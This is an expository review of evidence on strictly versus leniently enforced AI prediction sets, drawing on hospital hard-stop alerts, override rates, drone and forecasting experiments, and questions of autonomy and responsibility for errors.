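People were slow to accept this tip. The server takes 12 steps to cook a burger, while the sous-chef takes eight. Players had learned in the earlier rounds to keep the server away from cooking. Adherence more than doubled over the four rounds but stayed below adherence to the earlier players' tip. One participant wrote, "At first I didn't follow it because it seemed counter intuitive". Another tried the tip twice, did badly both times and gave up.

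Adherence to a tip was a poor measure of its usefulness. Players with no tip had the server cook once about as often as players advised to do so. High adherence to that tip therefore mostly reflected what people would have done anyway. The tip was also wrong, since the best strategy requires the server to cook twice. Adherence to prediction sets has the same problem, because a person who answers from the set may already have had that answer in mind.

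Bastani and colleagues also found that players who saw the best tip learned other parts of the optimal strategy that nobody had told them about. Some had tried both following and ignoring the tip before they understood its value. A strict rule would have prevented the early refusals, but also this kind of comparison.

Forcing players to follow a single tip might not have brought the full benefit, because they also had to reorganise the other jobs around it. Players who were advised to have the sous-chef plate twice finished more slowly than players who received no tip, even though this is also part of the optimal strategy. The researchers think the tip probably misled players because it concerned the end of the game, when little time could still be saved, and did not address the delays in cooking.

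## Hospital alerts that block an order and alerts that can be overridden

In many hospitals, doctors order drugs and tests through software that checks each order for possible mistakes. Some of its alerts block the order, while others let the doctor continue. These alerts provide evidence about professionals treating real patients, which the experiments with online participants lack. However, this evidence applies to prediction sets only by analogy, because most alerts follow fixed rules, such as a list of drugs that doctors should not combine. They also block or warn against one option instead of offering a shortlist learned from data.

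A hard stop is an alert that blocks the order. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, also count an alert as a hard stop if only a third party, such as a pharmacist, can lift the block. A soft stop lets the clinician continue, sometimes only after giving a reason. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians who overrode a suggested order for high blood pressure had to pick a reason from a list, such as "will discuss with patient".

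Usage of the term "hard stop" varies. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* classifies an alert as a hard stop if the prescriber must respond before moving on, a definition that would include the blood pressure alert.

### The warfarin trial

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe a randomized trial that they and their colleagues ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing them together.

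The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, to this standard practice or to a "nearly" hard stop. Clinicians in the second group who tried to combine the drugs saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. They could override the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering that they were prescribing the antibiotic to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that occurs mainly in people with weak immune systems. They gave that reason for only seven alerts.

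The desired response was not to reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57% of the 194 alerts in the nearly hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when an alert would have appeared. They therefore reordered the drug after 43% of alerts, about half the control group's rate of 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who saw the alert as 88% less likely to reorder, which is the reduction in the odds. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined, though the groups still differed at the end.

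The control group had no soft stop, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the block from the effect of seeing a warning while placing the order. It could also have missed changes that clinicians in the control group made after the ten-minute limit, following a call from the pharmacist.

The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. It eventually approved the trial with monthly monitoring, which found four patients in the nearly hard-stop group whose treatment was delayed or not given. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three. The researchers found no record of an infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the board considered the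 four cases serious enough to stop the trial early. The alerts involved 52 patients, so if all four were among them, the block disrupted treatment for about 8%.

The wording of the message may have contributed to the warfarin delays. It instructed clinicians ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first, and it mentioned calling the pharmacy only for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, not for those who urgently needed warfarin.

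Some patients need both drugs, for instance some with HIV, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. It reports that about 300 patients a year still received both after the trial, when the hospitals relied on calls from pharmacists. Strom and Schinnar write that it is unclear whether preventing the combination did more good than the delays did harm. Finding out would require checking for bleeding and other harm in the records of patients who received both drugs.

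### Hard stops compared with soft stops

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which quotes the review at length, reports that hard stops improved care processes and patients' outcomes in roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured them. Only four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and three of these favoured hard stops. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for restraining patients, and found that hard and soft stops both did better than no alert but did not differ from each other. None of the studies compared how often the two kinds led to adverse events, so the review cannot show whether the greater effect of hard stops is worth the extra risk.

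Some of the strongest results concern duplicate laboratory tests at the Cleveland Clinic. In *Reducing duplicate testing* (2015), Procop, Keating and colleagues report that a hard stop, which blocked the order, was effective 92.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for a soft stop that doctors could bypass without a reason. The hard stop saved $16.08 per alert and the soft stop saved $3.52. Part of the difference may come from the hospitals. Today's Hospitalist's *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (2014) explains that the hard stop ran at the main campus and the soft stop at regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many might still give written orders to a clerk. But the main campus had tried a soft stop first, and doctors ignored it.

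Blocking a duplicate test is also unusually safe. The hard stop showed doctors the patient's most recent result, so they often had the information they wanted. A doctor who still needed the test could phone the laboratory and explain why. Doctors had insisted on this option before accepting the system but used it for only 3% of orders.

The gap was smaller in studies of testing for *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes diarrhea in hospital patients. Laxatives also cause diarrhea, so hospitals discourage testing patients who have recently taken them. Rock, Abosi and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems to Reduce Unnecessary Clostridioides difficile Testing*, found that testing fell by 33% in nine hospitals with hard stops and by 23% in four with soft stops. Sonia, Dzieniszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Head-to-Head Comparison of “Soft Stop” and “Hard Stop”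 alerts*, tried the two in turn at one hospital. The hospital's infection rate fell with the hard stop but did not change with the soft stop, even though a physician spent six months asking colleagues who ignored the soft stop to cancel the test.

That fall is hard to interpret because US hospitals report infections from positive tests, so blocking tests can lower the reported rate even if just as many patients are ill. A better check is whether patients were harmed because doctors did not test them. Mizusawa, Small and colleagues (2019), in *Prescriber Behavior in Clostridioides difficile Testing*, report no related adverse events at three hospitals where software reduced testing by a quarter to just over a third. They also found that senior clinicians followed the software more often than interns and residents did.

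In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital whose prescription review system used three levels of enforcement at once. The system flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024.

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Share not issued |
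|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

These differences are very large, but nobody assigned the levels at random. If the prescriptions at the mandatory level contained the most obvious mistakes, doctors might have withdrawn more of them anyway. The type of problem did matter. Doctors withdrew 68% of the prescriptions flagged for a wrong dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis.

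Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, can combine both designs. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, the pumps had a soft maximum dose that staff could exceed and a higher, hard maximum that they could not. Over three years, staff overrode 79% of the 10,168 alerts at the soft maximum. The hard maximum stopped only 160 attempts. The researchers examined 20 of these and found that 15 were real discrepancies, while in the other five staff may have been trying to fill the pump's tubing quickly. Some of the programmed doses were many times the hard maximum. A hard stop seems easier to justify when it applies only to such extreme cases.

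### How clinicians get around a block

Ten studies in the Powers review reported on users' experience, and three of them found that clinicians accepted hard stops poorly and worked around them. One hospital required doctors to record the aim of chemotherapy in a note template. Documentation did not improve, and doctors said they avoided the template because of the hard stops. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the alert. In the third, many clinicians clicked through a mandatory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory records.

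Clinicians accepted the alerts more readily where hospitals involved them in the design, revised the alerts several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed their acceptance to how rarely the hard stops appeared.

Requiring an answer can also work well. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support with Mandatory versus Voluntary Venous Thromboembolism Risk* covers nearly 225,000 hospital patients whose doctors were supposed to record the risk of a blood clot. They did so for 42.4% of patients when the assessment was voluntary and for almost 98% in the last stage of the mandatory system. More patients received the recommended preventive treatment, and fewer had clots in hospital, though clots after discharge became more common. The hospitals also trained staff intensively and fitted the assessment better into their work, so the requirement was not the only cause. Doctors could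 still record whatever risk they judged correct, whereas strict enforcement limits which answers an expert can give.

### How often clinicians override soft alerts

Doctors override most drug alerts in many hospitals. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts are overridden, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that the rate can exceed 90%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts at a Saudi hospital were overridden.

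These rates differ greatly from those for prediction sets, where people answered outside the set in at most 8% of cases in the main experiments with high coverage, but the two are measured differently. An alert appears only after a doctor has chosen an option that the software flags, whereas the experiments counted every answer, including those where the person would have chosen an option in the set anyway. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, the software raised alerts for 10.5% of orders. If doctors overrode 90% of such alerts, they would go against the software in about 9% of all orders, which is much closer to the rates for prediction sets.

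A doctor can also override an alert while accepting its warning. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason for an override was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27.1%). These doctors kept the drug but apparently took precautions against the danger. A prediction set leaves less room for such partial agreement.

Judging overrides requires looking at the patients' records. The study with the 10.5% alert rate did this for 382 cases involving frequently overridden alerts, and reviewers considered only 7.3% of the alerts clinically relevant. The researchers had chosen these alerts because they expected them to be less relevant, so the figure doesn't apply to drug alerts in general. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) reports that prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409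 alerts that the software rated very severe, but pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them. One combination of blood thinners caused about half the alerts, and the software often ignored facts about the patient that would have shown there was no danger.

Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that appeared if a physician opened a patient's medication list before the pharmacist had finished with it. Overriding such an alert is not evidence of poor judgment. But frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also dismiss the rare alert that matters. A low share of inappropriate overrides therefore does not show that clinicians read each alert carefully.

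Better rules can reduce overrides without stricter enforcement. In April 2024, pharmacists at the Shanghai hospital corrected the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. Flagged prescriptions for the spray rose from 2–4 a month to 3,022 in May, and over the year doctors withdrew 85% of them.

A doctor may also know something that the software does not use. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts warning that a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients with a record of taking such painkillers before and about 4% for the rest. The rates alone don't show whether clinicians knew that the earlier treatment had caused no problems or renewed a familiar prescription without much thought.

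### Requiring a reason

Asking for a reason discourages some overrides, but it may do little to filter out the bad ones. At the Shanghai hospital, about 97% of flagged prescriptions went through once the doctor had given a reason. Online pharmacists reviewed prescriptions with a reason, but they saw only 1.1% of all flagged prescriptions. They approved 80% of those they decided on, which suggests most of these overrides were defensible, although they had only 30 seconds to respond.

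Doctors could also override a pharmacist's objection by giving a further reason. They did so for 60 of 220 objections, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead. Tang and colleagues did not follow the patients, so we don't know whether the doctors or the pharmacists were right.

### AI systems in hospitals

No published study appears to have tested the same deployed AI system both when clinicians had to follow its advice and when they could refuse it. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026) compares systems that hospitals built into the daily workflow with those that only sent passive alerts. Its examples include machine-learning prompts that raised the rate of documented conversations with seriously ill patients from 3.4% to 13.5%. Such prompts leave the decision to the clinician, so a system built into the workflow can change behaviour without forcing clinicians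 to comply.

### What carries over to prediction sets

A hospital that enforced prediction sets would need an exception for urgent cases in which the set leaves out the right answer. An exception alone is not enough, since treatment in the warfarin trial was delayed even though clinicians could call the pharmacy. The exception has to be fast and cover every answer the set might exclude. One option is the rule in Shanghai, where a prescription with a documented reason went through if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds.

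If choosing an option outside the prediction set is too easy, though, people may do it for convenience. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a paper on cabinets that dispense drugs to hospital staff, describes nurses using the emergency override to avoid queues. Cleveland doctors phoned the laboratory for 3% of orders. This shows that having to phone deters most people, but not whether it mainly deters mistaken overrides.

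Strict prediction sets could also lead to workarounds. A doctor who disagreed with every diagnosis in the set could click one to get past the screen and write her real diagnosis in the notes. Designers who used the recorded answers to choose alpha would then be tuning the system on some answers that the doctors didn't believe.

The hospital results are much less informative about how accurate strict sets would be. Most of the studies measured whether clinicians stopped doing what the software flagged, and a block can do well on that measure even if many of the orders it prevents were right. In the photograph experiments, researchers knew the correct label and could count both kinds of error.

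A hard stop also restricts doctors less than a strict set does. It rules out one order and leaves the alternatives open, whereas a strict set of three labels out of 16 rules out 13. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes the nearest hospital equivalent of a strict set, "restriction of choice", in which the hospital removes a test from the ordering menu. Removing tests reduced testing and spending in all the studies of this kind in the review, but those results don't show whether any patient missed a test they needed.

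Doctors can usually check a fixed rule for themselves, for example by seeing whether a patient has in fact taken laxatives recently and whether it matters. A prediction set comes without a reason to check, so a doctor has less to go on when deciding whether to ask for an exception. A wrongly blocked order may also leave the patient without treatment until someone intervenes, while a strict set that misses the right diagnosis leads the doctor to record a wrong one, and other staff may act on it without knowing that she disagreed.

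## How people experience the loss of choice

A strictly enforced prediction set takes options away from a person, but she may not feel controlled by it, and she may still want to use the system. Suppose she thinks a noisy photograph shows a dog, and the system limits her to dog, cat and bear. It has removed 13 of her 16 options, but she didn't want any of those 13 and may hardly notice the rule. If she thinks the photograph shows an elephant, the same set stops her from giving her answer. She may resent this and still keep using the system because it usually helps her.

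### Measuring control and willingness

Researchers can see how many options a person has, but they have to ask her how much control she feels. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of AI help for people who report illegal online content, uses separate questionnaire items for feeling in control, feeling responsible for the outcome and being able to override the AI easily. Someone may find overriding the AI easy and still feel that she was "just following the AI suggestions".

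Researchers can measure willingness to use a system by asking people about it or by offering them a real choice. A questionnaire answer has no consequences for the respondent, so a choice between using the system and working alone, with pay that depends on accuracy, is better evidence. However, that choice also reflects how well people expect to do by themselves.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez directly compared accuracy under strict and lenient enforcement, but they did not measure how free people felt to make their own decisions. No known study compares enforced and optional prediction sets on autonomy, satisfaction, responsibility or willingness to use the system. The most similar experiments restricted people in other ways.

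### Drone pilots with one, two, four or six options

Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, asked 274 online participants to monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each person saw ten 40-second flights that ended in an emergency, such as a failing battery or strong wind, and had seven seconds to pick one of six actions. A simulated AI system greyed out actions so that people could not select them, leaving one, two, four or all six available depending on the group. In the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the system always left it available. Participants learned after each decision whether the drone had crashed.

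After rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10, participants rated two statements about autonomy from 1 to 7. One was "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". The other, scored in reverse, was that the available actions restricted them so much that they could hardly make their own decisions. They also rated how important and meaningful the work was. The averages below are calculated from the published statistical model.

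| Actions available | Autonomy, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Meaningfulness, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.10 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.86 | 4.72 |
| Two | 4.62 | 5.09 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.32 | 5.18 |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.77 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.15 | 5.27 |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.36 | 5.43 |

People with only one available action felt less autonomous than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The study had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small difference between two options and six. People with only one action still rated their autonomy slightly above 4, the middle of the scale.

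Faas and colleagues report that the effects grew over time. The gap in autonomy between one action and six roughly doubled by round 5 but had not grown further by round 9. The gap in meaningfulness kept widening, from 0.31 to 0.50 to 0.71. The number of actions had no clear effect on how much fun people had. People with one action found the task less demanding than people with four or six.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks*, a later paper on the experiment, that only the restriction to one action clearly improved accuracy. That improvement was guaranteed because the remaining action was always correct. Overall, the other three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In a more detailed analysis, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two after the first round, but the gap had almost disappeared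 by round 9.

Cutting the options from six to two may have changed so little because of how the researchers chose which ones to keep. They kept the right action and the ones that participants in an earlier study had chosen most often. The system therefore mostly removed actions that few people wanted, which would have little effect on their accuracy or sense of freedom. A prediction set can leave out the answer a person favours, so losing options could feel worse with prediction sets.

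Under a strict system, people would often have no choice in one case and several options in the next, because many prediction sets hold only one label. This experiment kept those conditions apart, so it doesn't show how people would feel about the mixture. It also didn't test a lenient version, in which the system marks its preferred actions but lets people choose any action.

### Letting people change a forecast

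Earlier experiments suggested that having some control matters more than having a lot. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, published in *Management Science* in 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied whether people would use a statistical model they knew was imperfect. Participants used nine facts about each of a set of high school students to forecast how the student had ranked on a maths test, from 0 to 100. They learned that the model was off by 17.5 points on average, and earned a bonus for accurate forecasts.

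Most groups had to choose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's. The groups differed in how far they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

| Study | Changes allowed to the model's 20 forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% |
| 1 | Any change to 10 forecasts | 73% |
| 1 | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 76% |
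| 2 (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| 2 | Up to 10 points on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 5 points on every forecast | 71% |
| 2 | Up to 2 points on every forecast | 68% |

Letting people change forecasts by only 2 points persuaded almost as many of them as allowing 10. People also left much of this freedom unused, changing forecasts by an average of 5.0 points when allowed up to 10 and 1.3 when allowed up to 2.

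Letting people change the model's forecast by at most 2 points resembles strict enforcement, because they must answer within a narrow range. Banning all changes resembles a strict set with a single label. On this reading, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept a small strict range much more readily than a single imposed answer. This fits the drone experiment, in which people felt much freer with two options than with one.

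The third study, with 818 people, comes closest to comparing strict and lenient enforcement on satisfaction. For the first ten forecasts, participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, could adjust them by up to 10 points, or could adjust them freely. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and about equally satisfied whether or not the adjustments were limited. They also rated the model's performance more highly and, after learning how well they had done, were more likely to choose the model again for the next ten forecasts. In this second round, limited adjustments led to better forecasts than unlimited ones.

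Unlike a prediction set, the range in these experiments had no chosen coverage. Since the model's average error was 17.5 points, the right answer must often have been more than 10 points from its forecast. People were still satisfied with the limit, perhaps because they seldom wanted to move the forecast further.

In the first two studies, participants who could change the forecasts were more accurate mainly because more of them used the model. The same benefit is possible with prediction sets if experts can decide whether to use the system. As an invented example, suppose experts are right 76% of the time alone, 87% with a strict system and 85% with a lenient one. If 60% of them would use the strict system and 80% the lenient one, overall accuracy is 82.6% with the strict system and 83.2% with the lenient one. With these accuracies, the lenient system gives better overall results if it has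 over 22% more users than the strict one. This assumes that experts who would use the system and those who wouldn't are equally skilled. The advantage disappears if an employer requires everyone to use the system.

### Why dislike does not show lower accuracy

People may dislike a design that improves their decisions. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested interfaces designed to make people think before accepting AI advice, for example by showing the advice only after people had made a first decision. Participants gave less favourable ratings to interfaces that reduced overreliance, the habit of following AI advice even when it is wrong. These interfaces left all options open, so the ratings concern extra effort more than lost choice.

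Faas and colleagues summarise two other experiments that concern control more directly. In a 2021 study by Triparna de Vreede and colleagues, people who always saw the AI support felt less autonomous but performed better than people who could decide each time whether to reveal it. Faas and colleagues suspect that the second group did worse because they used the mostly accurate support less. In a 2024 study of assembly-line training, Mario Passalacqua and colleagues found that people felt less autonomous and less motivated when a system made every decision than when they took part in deciding.

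In an experiment reported in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025), participants answered questions with help from AI or human agents. Some commented that they disliked having to use an agent even when they were confident they knew the answer. The researchers picked out comments they found revealing, so these don't show how common the dislike was. Performance was generally lower in a "lock-in" version of the task than in the version without it.

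Feelings are a poor guide to accuracy partly because an expert feels blocked whenever she wants an answer outside the set, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the invented example used earlier for the break-even condition, coverage was 95%, and people wanted an answer outside the set in 4% of the cases where the set contained the right answer and 30% of the cases where it didn't. Over 10,000 cases, an expert under strict enforcement would feel blocked 530 times, but the answer she wanted would have been right in only 105 of them, about one in five. If she never learned the correct answers, she could not tell those 105 cases from the rest.

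Dissatisfaction might still reduce accuracy over time. Someone who finds her work meaningless may put less thought into choosing from the set, or may leave the job. Faas and colleagues cite research on work in general that links autonomy to motivation and job satisfaction, but their participants used the system for only about ten minutes.

In the groups with a choice of actions, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about 5 percentage points higher accuracy. Feeling free may improve decisions, but success may also have made participants feel more in control, since they gave their ratings after learning whether they had saved the drone.

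### What professionals do and report

A 2021 case study of loan officers by Franz Strich, Anne-Sophie Mayer and Marina Fiedler gives the clearest example of professionals reacting to a loss of choice. According to Faas and colleagues, the officers' main tasks were to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. Some began to manipulate the information to influence the decision again. Hospital staff have found similar ways around alerts that block their orders. A case study can show that such behaviour happens, but not how common it is or whether the officers' preferred decisions were better.

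*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked software developers how much autonomy they would accept from AI in their work. At one level of autonomy, the AI's decisions take effect by default and the developer can veto them. Developers with more AI experience and a higher tolerance for risk were more willing to accept this arrangement. One participant who was unwilling to accept it wrote that in high-stakes situations "the responsibility should remain with experienced professionals".

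The link with experience may arise because people give up control after seeing AI work well, or because people who trust AI from the start use it more. The estimate was barely statistically significant. The developers kept a veto even at this level, so their answers don't measure whether they would accept a system without one.

### Whether a small escape route is enough

These findings have two possible interpretations. A limited option to choose outside the prediction set may be enough to make people accept a restrictive system, with little loss of accuracy. Or people may come to accept restriction without any such option once they see that the restriction improves their results.

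The forecasting experiments support giving people a little freedom to depart from the model, since being able to change a forecast by 2 points made them much more willing to use it. But lenient prediction sets usually allow far more freedom, because people can give any answer in every case. In the experiment that tested this directly, people were less accurate with that much freedom.

A system could instead let experts override the prediction set a limited number of times. In the first forecasting study, people who could change any 10 of their 20 forecasts had a similar allowance, and 73% of them chose the model. If an expert could choose a label outside the set in at most 2 of every 100 cases, and otherwise chose the same labels as under strict enforcement, her accuracy would be at most 2 percentage points lower. She might save her overrides for cases in which she was very sure. But a doctor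 might use up her overrides before seeing a patient for whom the set was clearly wrong, so a hospital would still need an exception for emergencies.

The idea that good results alone make people accept restriction has less support. In the drone experiment, people given only one action saw it succeed round after round, yet they felt less autonomous than the others and found the task less meaningful. However, the researchers measured these feelings without offering participants a choice between this system and a freer one. Participants might have kept the restriction if their pay had depended on saving the drone.

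Dietvorst and colleagues also describe their 2015 work, in which many people refused to use an algorithm even after seeing it outperform a human. Seeing its mistakes put them off, although the human made larger ones. People under strict enforcement would also see mistakes, including some they could have avoided on their own. But the algorithm in the 2015 work made the whole forecast, whereas a strict set with several labels leaves people part of the decision, so they might judge it more kindly.

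A direct test would have people work with both strict and lenient sets, show them their accuracy with each, and then let them choose one for further paid work. Without such a test, the evidence favours leaving people some choice, but it doesn't show that they need to be able to choose answers outside the set.

### Responsibility for an unavoidable error

Strict enforcement also raises a question of fairness, regardless of average accuracy or whether people like the rule. If a non-empty set omits the right diagnosis and the patient is harmed, the record shows a diagnosis that the doctor selected, even though the system did not let her select the right one.

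The last round of the drone experiment produced an error of this kind. Every available action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026, *Don't blame me*). People with only one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. People with one action were also less inclined to think they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it.

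Participants with several options felt more responsible, even though none of the participants could have saved the drone. Similarly, a doctor who has to choose from a strict set of three wrong diagnoses may later blame herself for choosing badly, even though the other two were also wrong.

The responsibility that people lose may not pass to anyone else. Faas and colleagues found no difference between the groups in ratings of the developer's responsibility. They state in their abstract that judgments of the AI system's responsibility did not change either, but in their results they report a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. They asked about each party separately, so ratings could fall for every party. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants instead placed responsibility on a slider between two team members. Whatever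 one member loses on such a slider, the other gains, so it cannot show that people hold everyone less responsible.

Lenient enforcement lets the expert avoid the error, but it also exposes her to more blame. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues report four experiments on machines that let a person take over control in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*. People preferred having this option, but when the machine made a mistake, observers blamed the person more if the option existed, even if she had no time or ability to use it. A doctor who follows a misleading set under lenient enforcement may also be blamed more. Yet when Babbar and colleagues showed people sets that held only wrong labels, more than 90% of answers still came from those sets, so it seems harsh to blame one doctor for doing what most people do.

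Faas and colleagues warn that designers might offer "pseudo-choices", which make people feel responsible without letting them affect the result. They argue that pseudo-choices should not satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. By this standard, a strictly enforced set that omits the right answer gives the expert only a pseudo-choice, however many labels it contains.

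Once an organisation that enforces prediction sets knows the right answer, it can at least check whether the set contained that answer. If a non-empty set left it out, the organisation should attribute the error to the system, not the expert.
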